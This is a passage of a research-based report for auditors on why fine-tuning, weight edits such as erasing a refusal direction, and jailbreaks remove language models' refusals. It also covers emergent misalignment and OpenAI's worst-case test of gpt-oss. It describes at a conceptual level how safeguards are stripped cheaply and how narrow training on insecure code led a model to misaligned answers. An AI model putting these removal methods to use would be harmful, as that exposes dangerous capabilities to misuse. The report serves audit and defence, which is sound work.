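Chen and colleagues tested the predictions on Llama-2-7B. Safety gaps shrank when the substitute data resembled the original more closely, and a model trained to edit code lost the least skill. Limiting how far the weights could move kept the safety gap small but held back learning more than adding examples did. However, they used Orca, a general collection of tasks such as summarising and reasoning, to stand in for safety training data, and they did not count refusals. The experiment therefore shows how new training competes with old training,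 but not how often the model still refuses harmful requests.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that training can weaken safety even if it starts out avoiding the directions in which changes to the weights affect safety, contrary to another common assumption. According to its mathematical analysis, the curvature of the task's loss bends the path of training towards those directions. The predicted loss of alignment grows with the fourth power of training time, so twice as much training would do sixteen times the damage. Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured a less regular pattern, in which safety generally got worse during the first two passes over the data and then partly recovered, for reasons they could not explain.

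### How well the remedies work

The easiest remedy may be to train more carefully. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) argues that poor training settings cause much of the reported damage. Better settings brought the rate of harmful answers below 5 percent in tests on two Llama models, where earlier work had reported 16 percent. The LoRA results with 100 examples fit this view, but those with 5,000 fit it less well because harmful answers became common while the model's other abilities hardly suffered.

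*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested several published remedies over longer training. Ordinary fine-tuning on openly harmful data raised a Llama model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5 percent to nearly 100 percent within 20 passes. The remedies delayed the rise considerably, but none stopped it. Training on mathematics and code caused a similar but smaller rise.

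Safe LoRA, which corrects the weight changes after training to keep them in line with the original safety training, has had more independent testing than most such methods. Its results depend heavily on the task. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, one version with Safe LoRA lost less than a point of accuracy and gave harmful answers 3.2 percent of the time, down from 6.9 percent without it. When they trained Qwen-3-8B on science questions, both of the Safe LoRA versions they chose were less accurate and more harmful than the version without it.

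A remedy can also preserve safety by preventing the customer's training from working. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) compared remedies on Qwen-3.5-4B. Before task training, the model had a harmfulness score of 0.350 and solved 17 percent of a set of mathematics problems. Ordinary training raised the share solved to 63 percent and the harmfulness score to 0.637. Safe LoRA kept the harmfulness score at 0.358, but the model solved only 13.5 percent of the problems. On two simpler tasks, classifying film reviews and news articles, Safe LoRA reduced accuracy slightly or not at all.

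Newer methods reportedly offer better trade-offs between safety and task performance. *RefusalGuard* (2026) claims to preserve refusals after training on medical and general data with only a small loss of skill, but its developers ran the test themselves. An auditor who hears that a customer used a protective method should therefore ask for safety and task results from the customer's own model.

### Emergent misalignment

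Narrow training on flawed data can change a model's behavior in areas the data didn't cover. According to Fraser and colleagues, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and found that it then gave misaligned answers to several unrelated questions, an effect they named emergent misalignment. This goes beyond a loss of refusals, because it can occur even when the questions don't ask for anything harmful.

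A software company could accidentally include insecure code in its training data by using its old programs. The experiment doesn't show whether a few scattered flaws would have the same effect as a training set built around them. But it does mean that an auditor who tests a coding model only on coding requests could miss a serious change.

### Measuring a customised model

Automated judges can mislabel the answers of a model that fine-tuning has made less coherent. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen-3-4B on a science quiz with one-letter answers, and its measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0 to 48.7 percent. They found that one version trained this way mostly answered safety questions with single letters, many of which the judge had marked as unsafe. The choice of test questions can also reverse the result. After mathematics training, Llama-3.1-8B scored as safer than the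 original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set of plainly harmful requests.

Whether a model refuses also depends partly on chance. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), which examined refusals in general, found that asking each question only once misclassifies 7.6 percent of requests. Fraser and colleagues found that raising the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, made their fine-tuned Llama models comply more often on average but made no clear difference to the Mistral models.

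The usual margin of error accounts for the choice of questions but not for random variation between training runs. For SORRY-Bench's 440 requests, it is about 4 percentage points either way. In the widest gap that Fraser and colleagues found between seeds, one version of the Llama model complied with 73 percent of requests and another with 82 percent. An auditor would report 69 to 77 percent for the first and 78 to 86 percent for the second, and these ranges don't overlap.

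An auditor therefore cannot rely on a safety report on the original model to assess control risk as low for a customised one. The report doesn't even reliably predict whether customisation will make the model more or less safe, since some models improve and one with a perfect score ended up among the worst. For an opinion on one particular version, the auditor needs repeated tests of that version. An opinion on a customer's fine-tuning process, which may produce a new version every month, also requires several training runs with different seeds.

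Repeating a run on a small model need not be expensive. Fraser and colleagues paid $17.42 for each GPT-4o-mini run on the Alpaca data, so five runs cost less than $90. The auditor should warn the provider first, because OpenAI flagged the researchers' account for political campaigning, almost certainly over ten test questions on that subject, and they had to finish the study without those questions.

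## Why can so small a change to a model remove its refusals?

Refusals depend on a small part of what a model does, so a change to that part can remove them while the rest of the model keeps working. Researchers have found signs of this in the opening words of a model's replies, in its internal activity while it reads a request, and in its weights. These findings are compatible because each describes the same behaviour at a different level. Later experiments have qualified all of them, and some of the qualifications matter for protecting refusals.

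### The opening words of a reply

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token it knows, based on the request and the reply so far, and chooses the next token from those probabilities. Researchers can therefore compare two models position by position. They give both models the same request and the same partial reply, and measure how far the two sets of probabilities differ. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

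KL divergence = sum over all tokens of p × log(p / q)

Here p is the probability the safety-trained model gives a token, and q is the probability the base model gives it. The result is zero if the models agree and grows as they differ more.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, made this comparison for Llama 2 and Gemma models with about 7 billion weights. They took the 330 harmful requests from the 2023 experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo and had an altered copy of that model write a harmful answer to each. They then measured the divergence at every token of these answers and found that it was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would have.

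Such a shallow change can produce good behaviour because the probability of a complete harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that first token. Training can bring the product close to zero by reducing only the first probability. In the extreme case, the model never begins a harmful answer but would finish any that someone else began.

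The openings also have a strong effect on what follows. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with one of two stock refusal phrases for 96.1 percent of the harmful requests. When the researchers made its base model begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 percent. For the base version of Gemma, it fell from 85.4 to 1.0 percent. Neither base model had received safety training, but both had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who apologise and decline don't usually go on to help. Harmful openings also affect what follows, and the safety-trained Llama model gave harmful content for 42.1 percent of the requests when its reply started with the first five tokens of a harmful answer.

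Qi, Panda and colleagues trace this to the way developers train refusals. People who write example answers don't naturally write ones that start to comply and then refuse. Reinforcement learning doesn't teach models to make that switch either, because a model that reliably opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful continuation for the training to penalise.

Fine-tuning can quickly reverse a change of this kind. When the team trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the training pushed hardest for change at the first few tokens, where the model's probabilities were furthest from the examples. The rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two weight updates, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six.

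The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with a strong limit on how far it could shift the first five tokens and a much weaker limit on the rest. The rate of harmful answers ended at 4.6 percent, compared with 88.9 percent without the limits. This is better evidence than the divergence measurements alone, because it shows that protecting the first few tokens preserves much of the model's refusal behaviour. A provider could impose such limits in its own fine-tuning service, but someone who has downloaded the weights can train without them.

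Even when safety training mainly affects the first few words of a reply, the model can still register harm later on. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that signs of harm in a model's internal activity became clearer as a harmful answer grew longer, although the researchers had to insert special marker tokens to read them well. A model can therefore hold this information and still continue the harmful answer. Safety training can also affect more than the opening. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged form of training suppressed harmful answers about three times as strongly in total as the standard method, with much of the gain well beyond the first few words.

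### One direction in the model's activity

As a model processes a request, each layer passes a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, to the next. Unlike the model's weights, activations change with every request. Just as two numbers can give a point on a map, a list of activations gives a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. Moving in one direction through that space, like moving north-east on a map, changes the coordinates in fixed proportions to one another. Many researchers think that models represent concepts as directions, so that activations further along a direction express its concept more strongly.

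Arditi, Obeso and colleagues looked for such a direction in 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights (*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, 2024). They subtracted each model's average activations on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. This gave them a candidate direction, but on its own it showed only that the direction accompanies harmful requests.

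To test whether the direction also causes refusal, the researchers erased the component of the models' activations that lay along it. The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but the altered models refused far fewer and produced unsafe answers. When the researchers instead added the direction while the models processed 100 harmless requests, the models began to refuse those. One Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

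Arditi and colleagues could also make the erasure permanent by changing the weights. This may alter a great many weights, but the change is small in the sense that it only stops them from producing activity along one direction. Mathematicians call this a rank-one change. It requires no further training and no examples of harmful answers, and they estimated the computing cost at less than $5 for a model with 70 billion weights.

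The edit worked better on some models than on others. On a separate set of 159 harmful requests, the edited Qwen models with 7, 14 and 72 billion weights complied with 78 to 84 percent of them. The edited Llama 2 models complied much less often with their default standing instructions, which include safety guidelines. The smallest complied with 22.6 percent of requests when it had those instructions and 79.9 percent when it didn't. Erasing the direction therefore didn't remove everything that could make Llama 2 refuse. But standing instructions are a weak safeguard for a downloaded model, because whoever runs it chooses them.

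Arditi and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof and acknowledge they don't know what the direction means. It might represent harm or danger and lead to refusal only indirectly. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, and found that a model can still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can control refusal, which challenges the claim that there is only one.

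*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examined 11 kinds of refusal and found a different direction for each. Refusals based on safety or content policy resembled one another more than they resembled refusals made because the model lacked an ability or the request was unclear. But steering a model along any of the directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. These results weaken the claim that refusal consists of a single direction much more than they weaken the claim that matters for security, that changing one direction can be enough to switch refusal off.

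### A few percent of the weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights in the 7- and 13-billion-weight Llama 2 chat models that matter for refusing harmful requests but not for general ability. They estimated how much each model's refusals and ordinary answers depended on each weight. About 3 percent of the weights were important for refusals but not for ordinary answers.

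The researchers also split the model's large tables of weights into sums of simple components, each acting along one direction. The number of components is the table's rank. In the smaller model, fewer than 100 of 4,096 components, or about 2.5 percent, were specific to safety.

Removing the isolated weights raised the share of 100 harmful requests that got past the model's refusals from zero to more than 90 percent. The model's average accuracy on six tests of general ability fell from 58 percent but stayed above 50 percent. Guessing would score nearly 40 percent, because three of the tests have only two possible answers per question, so the drop is larger than it looks. Removing only a few components kept accuracy at 58 percent and still let 71 percent of the harmful requests through.

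The 3 percent excludes weights that also serve general ability, so it isn't everything the model uses to refuse. When the researchers instead removed the weights most important for safety, whether or not these had other uses, average accuracy fell to about 35 percent, which is no better than guessing. The part of the model that serves refusal alone seems to be small, but a model also needs ordinary language ability to understand that a request is harmful and to phrase a refusal.

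If fine-tuning removes refusals by damaging these few weights, freezing them should protect the model. Wei and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the smaller model on ordinary instructions while freezing some of its weights, starting with those most important for safety.

| Share of weights locked | Harmful requests not refused after 10 examples | After 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 94% |
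| 48% | 34% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 89% |

Locking two-thirds of the weights helped considerably against fine-tuning on ten examples but hardly at all against fine-tuning on a hundred. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism. The small number of safety-specific weights explains why a precise edit can remove refusals, but it can't fully explain why fine-tuning does.

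### Whether safety can be fenced off

Several methods for protecting a model during fine-tuning assume that safety is located in its own region of the weights. If it is, a developer could prevent later training from changing that region. Safe LoRA, whose results varied widely across tasks, relies on a version of this idea.

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. A subspace is the part of a larger space that a chosen set of directions covers, like the flat floor of a room. They compared each model's weights before and after safety training and found the main directions of change. They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of the resulting weight change that lay along those directions.

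The directions made both the harmful training and the mathematics training more effective than randomly chosen directions did. If they were specific to safety, they should have mattered more for the harmful training. The team also trained models on a mixture of 80 percent mathematics and 20 percent harmful answers, then removed the part of the change that lay along the supposed safety directions. As the models became less harmful, they also became worse at mathematics. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these are simply directions in which the model changes easily, whatever it is learning.

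The researchers also looked for a separate safety region by measuring how much the main directions of different changes to the model overlapped, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). In the models with standard post-training, the changes from harmful training overlapped more with those from mathematics training than with those from the original safety training. The researchers found no separate region in the activations either, since the activations for two sets of harmful requests sometimes overlapped less with each other than with those for mathematics problems.

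This last result and the evidence for a refusal direction can both be true, although they seem to conflict. The overlap measure compares the broad patterns that account for most of the activity, and one direction could control refusal while contributing little to them. Arditi and colleagues changed a direction and observed what the model did, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues measured how similar the patterns were.

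Together, the two findings imply that refusals are easier to remove than to protect. Someone who wants to remove them needs only one change that works, while a protective method has to block every change that would weaken them and still let the model learn. This is difficult if harmful and useful learning use the same directions.

Guo and colleagues suggest a link between these results and what they call output routing, the step that turns recognition of harm into refusal. When they measured how sensitive answers were to small changes in the weights, a single direction accounted for 49 percent of the sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27 percent for answers to a science quiz. In the second-to-last layer, the figures were 72 and 22 percent. By another estimate, however, refusals depended on 8 important directions and the quiz answers on 11, so refusal is more concentrated than a knowledge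 task but not wholly different. A narrow route near the output would explain why the first words matter so much, and why a model can still recognize harm after it stops refusing.

### Whether newer models resist editing better

Most of these experiments used models released in 2023 or 2024, and developers might since have made refusals harder to edit out. The creator of one recent editing method claims that methods based on a refusal direction often fail on the latest models. Young (2026) tested that claim on five pairs of older and newer open-weight models in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, and found that abliteration (practitioners' name for removing refusals by editing weights without further training) had not become uniformly harder.

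Young edited every model with several direction-based methods and with the recent one, which searches for an effective change without assuming that refusal lies along a direction. Each search had the same limit on how far the edited model could depart from the original on harmless requests, and roughly the same budget. Young then gave each model 972 harmful requests that were not used in the editing, and an automatic judge counted the refusals. The table gives the newer model's refusal rate minus the older one's, in percentage points. A positive number after editing means the newer model kept more of its refusals.

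| Older and newer model | Before editing | After direction-based editing (average) | After the recent method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B and Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409 and 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

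The results from the four larger pairs do not establish a general trend. The newer models kept an average of 12.8 points more refusal after direction-based editing, but the 95 percent interval runs from −13.9 to +39.5. With the recent method, they kept an average of only 1.3 points more, and the differences for individual pairs ranged from −26.0 to +34.4.

Newer models appear more resistant to editing partly because they refuse more to begin with. The newer large Qwen model refused 13.1 points more often than its predecessor before direction-based editing and 10.7 points more often afterward, so it hardly gained any resistance to the edit itself. The newer Mistral model refused 17.9 points more often than its predecessor before editing but slightly less often afterward, so its additional refusals didn't survive the edit.

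The OLMo result is the strongest sign of real progress. Young ran most of the edits only once, and repeated runs on the two small models showed that results can vary considerably by chance. OLMo's increase in refusals after direction-based editing was the only change between generations that clearly exceeded this variation under both of Young's estimates. But the improvement didn't extend to the recent method, which reduced the newer OLMo model's refusal rate to 10.8 percent. An altered copy already published by someone else had a refusal rate of 0.7 percent.

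The choice of test requests could reverse a finding. After direction-based editing, the newer Gemma model's refusal rate was 49.3 percentage points higher than the older one's on 200 requests for malicious code that Young had collected, but 6.8 points lower on 772 requests from public test sets. Differences in architecture also affected the results. Some of the models rescale each layer's output in a way that makes a direction-based edit incomplete. When Young corrected one editing method for this, the newer Gemma model's refusal rate fell by 19.9 points. This kind of resistance is a side effect of the model's design, so it is weak evidence about its safety training.

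Young didn't register the study's hypotheses in advance, and nobody has checked the automatic judge against human readers on the edited models' answers. The figures also count the refusals that remained after a fixed amount of searching, and a more persistent person might remove more. These limits make it hard to rank the model families. But at least one method brought every newer model's refusal rate down from at least 73 percent to about 40 percent or less, which still counts against the idea that newer models are reliably harder to edit.

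### What an auditor can infer from good behaviour

Before editing, the two OLMo models refused almost the same share of the harmful requests, 83.2 percent for the older model and 84.1 percent for the newer one. After Young edited both with the same direction-based method, the older model refused 3.6 percent and the newer one 65 percent. An auditor who had tested only the original models would have had no reason to treat their safety training differently.

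Refusal tests don't detect this difference because they measure how often a model refuses, and a model can refuse often for a shallow reason. The base Llama model had no safety training, yet it gave harmful answers to only 2.1 percent of requests when five words of apology were placed at the start of its replies. Qi, Panda and colleagues warn that shallow safety training "can appear safe in pre-deployment testing" and then fail as soon as something makes a reply begin differently. Testing more requests of the same kind would make the auditor's estimate of the refusal rate more precise, but it wouldn't show how easily someone could change that rate.

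Measurements inside the model may eventually help auditors. Wei and colleagues propose using the share of weights that serve only safety, alongside adversarial testing, to indicate how brittle a model's refusals are. A good score on this measure wouldn't be enough, because their experiment with locked weights shows that fine-tuning can work around the weights it counts.

Auditors can get more direct evidence by trying to remove the refusals and testing how often the model still refuses, but a single failed attempt proves little. One direction-based method left Gemma-4-31B refusing 90.1 percent of Young's harmful requests, about as many as before the edit, while the recent method left it refusing 0.6 percent. An auditor who had tried only the first method could have wrongly reported that the model's refusals were hard to remove.

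## Is a model still capable after its refusals are removed?

Removing a model's refusals usually leaves most of its knowledge intact, so how much the altered model could help someone do harm depends mainly on how capable it was before. In audit terms, the refusals are a control, and removing them exposes the inherent risk. Researchers have estimated that risk by testing models before and after removing their refusals. Before releasing one of its own models, OpenAI went further and trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible.

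### The safety gap

The safety gap is the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap for five of Meta's Llama 3 models, with 1 to 405 billion weights, and five of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion.

The most direct test would put realistic dangerous requests to each model and compare its answers with those of experts. The team knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself help an attacker. They therefore measured two things separately and multiplied them:

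effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

Accuracy is the share of nearly 4,000 public multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that the model answers correctly. The questions are harmless, but the score is used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The compliance rate is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers, as judged by another model. To keep refusals from lowering the accuracy score, the researchers treated the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer, even if it would have refused.

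The researchers removed refusals in two ways, by fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples and by erasing the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had found. Removing refusals hardly changed accuracy on the biology questions, which rose with size from about 55 percent for the smallest Llama model to about 85 percent for the largest. But it raised the share of dangerous requests the models answered from typically less than 5 percent to as much as 95 percent.

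Suppose that removal raises compliance from 4 to 95 percent in both the smallest and the largest Llama model. The smallest model's score then rises from 0.02 to 0.52, and the largest model's from 0.03 to 0.81. The larger model's score rises more because it knows more. An auditor who tested only the original models would see two scores close to zero. Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in both families, although the 70-billion-weight Llama model complied unusually often even before they altered it.

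The score is rough. Each question has four options, so a model that guessed at random but complied with 95 percent of requests would still score about 0.24. The researchers also acknowledge that multiplying accuracy by the compliance rate overstates the danger if models answer dangerous questions less well than harmless ones. They had to compress the 405-billion-weight model to fine-tune it on their hardware, and they could not apply the direction-based edit to it. The finding that the gap grows with model size is more reliable than any single value.

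### Compliance without competence

An altered model can look harmful because it no longer refuses, even though its answers have become useless. In an extreme case, one of the Llama models that Guo, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary examples complied with most harmful requests but did little better than guessing on a knowledge test.

Multiple-choice tests can miss milder damage, because picking a letter is easier than writing a correct explanation. When Dombrowski and colleagues asked their models 100 open-ended trivia questions, another model typically rated the fine-tuned versions 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the originals, although fine-tuning had barely changed their multiple-choice accuracy. The loss was smaller in larger models, and erasing the refusal direction caused almost none. An auditor who tests only a clumsily fine-tuned copy may therefore underestimate what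 a more careful person could get from the same model. *TamperBench* addresses this by not counting an attack as a success if the model loses more than a set amount of ability.

A model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused them all. A version that OpenAI had trained to comply scored above 20 percent, the company's estimate of expert performance.

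### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with about 117 billion weights, in August 2025. Developers of earlier open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI objected that determined attackers would modify the released version. They tried to find the most harm that someone could do with a modified copy.

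The team imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could do substantial further training but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. The team simulated this attacker using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, which most real attackers would lack.

OpenAI first rewarded a model for complying with harmful requests. The model's refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. OpenAI then trained separate versions to excel at biology and at cybersecurity. It trained the biology version to use a web browser and to do specialist tasks, including finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It trained the cybersecurity version on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, competition exercises that involve breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text.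 OpenAI did not release either version.

OpenAI judged the results against its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. In biology, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already placed o3, one of its closed models, below that threshold, so o3 served as a reference point. For the biology tests, OpenAI used a version of o3 that did not refuse.

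| Biology test | Expert score used for comparison | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | Below | One point above |
| Errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Below | Below |
| Errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | Below | Below |

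The one-point lead means little. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers the release version rather than the near-final version in the research paper, puts o3 first on this test. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that o3 led by 1.2 points on the multiple-choice test. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI, and the fine-tuned model's average was similar to o3's. The evidence that the fine-tuned model was weaker than o3 is therefore less clear than the table alone suggests.

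Cybersecurity training helped the model very little. It did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but the change was within the margin of error and left it below o3. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve three-quarters of them. None of the models could complete any of five simulated attacks on a computer network without help. Removing refusals could not help here, because the original gpt-oss never refused these tests. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon.

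OpenAI also examined how much releasing gpt-oss would add to what people could already download. It compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. On most of the biology tests, at least one of the three came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss. OpenAI had not fine-tuned these three for harm, and they might have scored higher if it had, which strengthens the claim that gpt-oss added little.

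However, a release that adds only a little risk can still add to a risk that is already large. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could gradually bring open-weight models to the High threshold, even if no single release makes a clear jump. The comparison also becomes easier to pass each time another developer releases a stronger model.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field, even after the fine-tuning. The results contributed to the company's decision to release the model. OpenAI's own team had removed nearly all of the refusals, so the group's conclusion relied on the model being too weak to cross the threshold without them, which is a judgment about inherent risk. An auditor could accept that judgment and still give the refusals no credit as a control.

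### What the outside reviewers questioned

METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the method before the release, as did SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI reports acting on 11 of them.

In its own account, METR (2025) classed six of its 17 recommendations as urgent. One was to separate failures caused by refusal from failures caused by lack of ability. Others concerned ProtocolQA, the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests at the time on which o3 had not beaten the experts. The conclusion that a model was below High could therefore depend heavily on this test. In response, OpenAI trained gpt-oss on more tasks like those in ProtocolQA and checked the test itself. It also added TroubleshootingBench, for which scientists wrote down protocols that they had used in the laboratory and that were not available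 online.

METR considers five of the six urgent recommendations implemented. The sixth asked for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose them or explain how it chose them. Outsiders can therefore check that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally scored below o3, but not how close either model was to the thresholds.

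METR's review had a narrow scope. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights, and its recommendations had to be ones that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. OpenAI did not ask it to consider attackers with more resources than the imagined attacker, or people who benefit from someone else's work. For example, a biology company might retrain the model extensively for legitimate research and then publish the new weights. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication.

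Wallace and colleagues give further reasons why their worst case may not be the true worst case. Their training sets were small, they gave the models only basic tools, and they did not try further pretraining on the biology that OpenAI had filtered out. One comparison suggests that adding this material back would not have helped much. OpenAI had roughly halved several of the biology datasets for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, another of its models. After similar training to remove refusals, the two performed about equally well on biology.

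### Stronger models in 2026

No developer appears to have published a test as detailed as OpenAI's for an open-weight model released in 2026. Such tests were already rare in 2025, when Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models after removing the safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight policy, warns that if a model isn't evaluated in advance, people may learn only after its release that it has crossed a dangerous threshold. Developers may be running such tests privately, but auditors can use the results only if developers share them.

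OpenAI's 2025 conclusion doesn't carry over to the more capable models released since, because it relied on gpt-oss being weaker than a closed model that was itself below High. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it was already treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months. If that lag holds, open-weight models released in 2026 could have abilities that OpenAI treated as High in 2025.

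Some evidence suggests that a model is still capable after its refusals are removed. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra says her team tested several open-weight models for biological risk and found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. The team also found that removing the safeguards was cheap and easy. Guerra was summarizing the study in an interview and gave no scores, so her account cannot show whether any particular model has crossed a threshold.

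The cybersecurity result may be even less durable, because gpt-oss failed mostly because it was weak in general skills that developers work hard to improve. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports Moonshot's claim that its open-weight Kimi K3 outperformed closed models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. Moonshot also acknowledges that Kimi K3 trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A model that can complete long programming projects has probably overcome some of the problems that held gpt-oss back, although building software is different from attacking it and Moonshot is describing its own product.

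Smaller models matter too, because more people can run and alter them. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), Meta designed Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights, to run on people's own machines. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues thought even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. Only a test of an altered copy could show whether Muse Glimmer has come close.

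*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that developers should judge open weights by what a well-resourced person could extract through fine-tuning, and should consider them dangerous at a lower threshold of released capability than a closed model. A developer that has already measured the fine-tuned version, as OpenAI did, can lower the threshold by less. It should still lower it somewhat, because a provider can monitor and withdraw a closed model but can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

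Even a very capable altered model would not be enough to give someone a biological weapon. RAND's Guerra calls getting information from a model "one small step" on a long path, since an attacker must still obtain materials, make and test the agent, and release it. She adds that it is very hard to test how much a model helps across all those steps. High scores on biology questions would justify a higher rating of inherent risk, but an auditor could not tell from them how much more likely an attack had become.

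## What do jailbreaks show about models nobody has altered?

Safety training can fail even if nobody has altered the model's weights. British government testers have jailbroken every leading model whose safeguards they have tested, although experts now need hours to jailbreak the best-defended systems, compared with minutes for some earlier ones. Much of that improvement seems to come from filters and monitoring around the model, so an auditor has to work out whether a jailbreak test measured those controls or the safety training itself.

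### An explanation from 2023

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses in how developers train models. (This is a different Wei from the one who looked for safety-specific weights.) The first weakness is that developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and these goals can conflict. A jailbreak exploits the conflict with a prompt that the model can refuse only by breaking an instruction or continuing the text in an unlikely way. The published method on which OpenAI based GPT-4's training also penalised the model for moving too far from its base version, which traded some safety for the older goals.

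The second weakness is that pretraining includes many more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may therefore understand a harmful request in a form that it never learned to refuse.

The researchers tried 30 jailbreak methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests from the developers' own safety testing. The models had presumably been trained to refuse these requests. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4 answered one of the 32 and Claude answered none. The best single method succeeded on 94 percent of the requests with GPT-4 and 84 percent with Claude, and at least one method worked for every request on both models. At least one of the three best methods also worked on 96 percent of 317 new requests with GPT-4 and 99 percent with Claude.

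To test their explanation, the researchers removed the part of a jailbreak meant to create the conflict between goals. In one case, the jailbreak's success rate on GPT-4 fell from 25 percent to zero. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because outsiders could not examine how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models. The researchers also judged only whether an answer addressed the request, not whether it was accurate.

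Claude resisted every jailbreak of one popular type, probably because Anthropic had trained it against that type, but other types still worked. GPT-4 was vulnerable to some inputs that GPT-3.5 Turbo was not capable enough to understand. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem and that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

The models in that study are now old, but its conclusion about size has held up. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later tested many models, general capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance to attack. Defences have changed more since 2023. Developers now train models against many more jailbreaks, and several have added monitoring systems that can stop an answer while the model is writing it.

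### How much effort a jailbreak takes now

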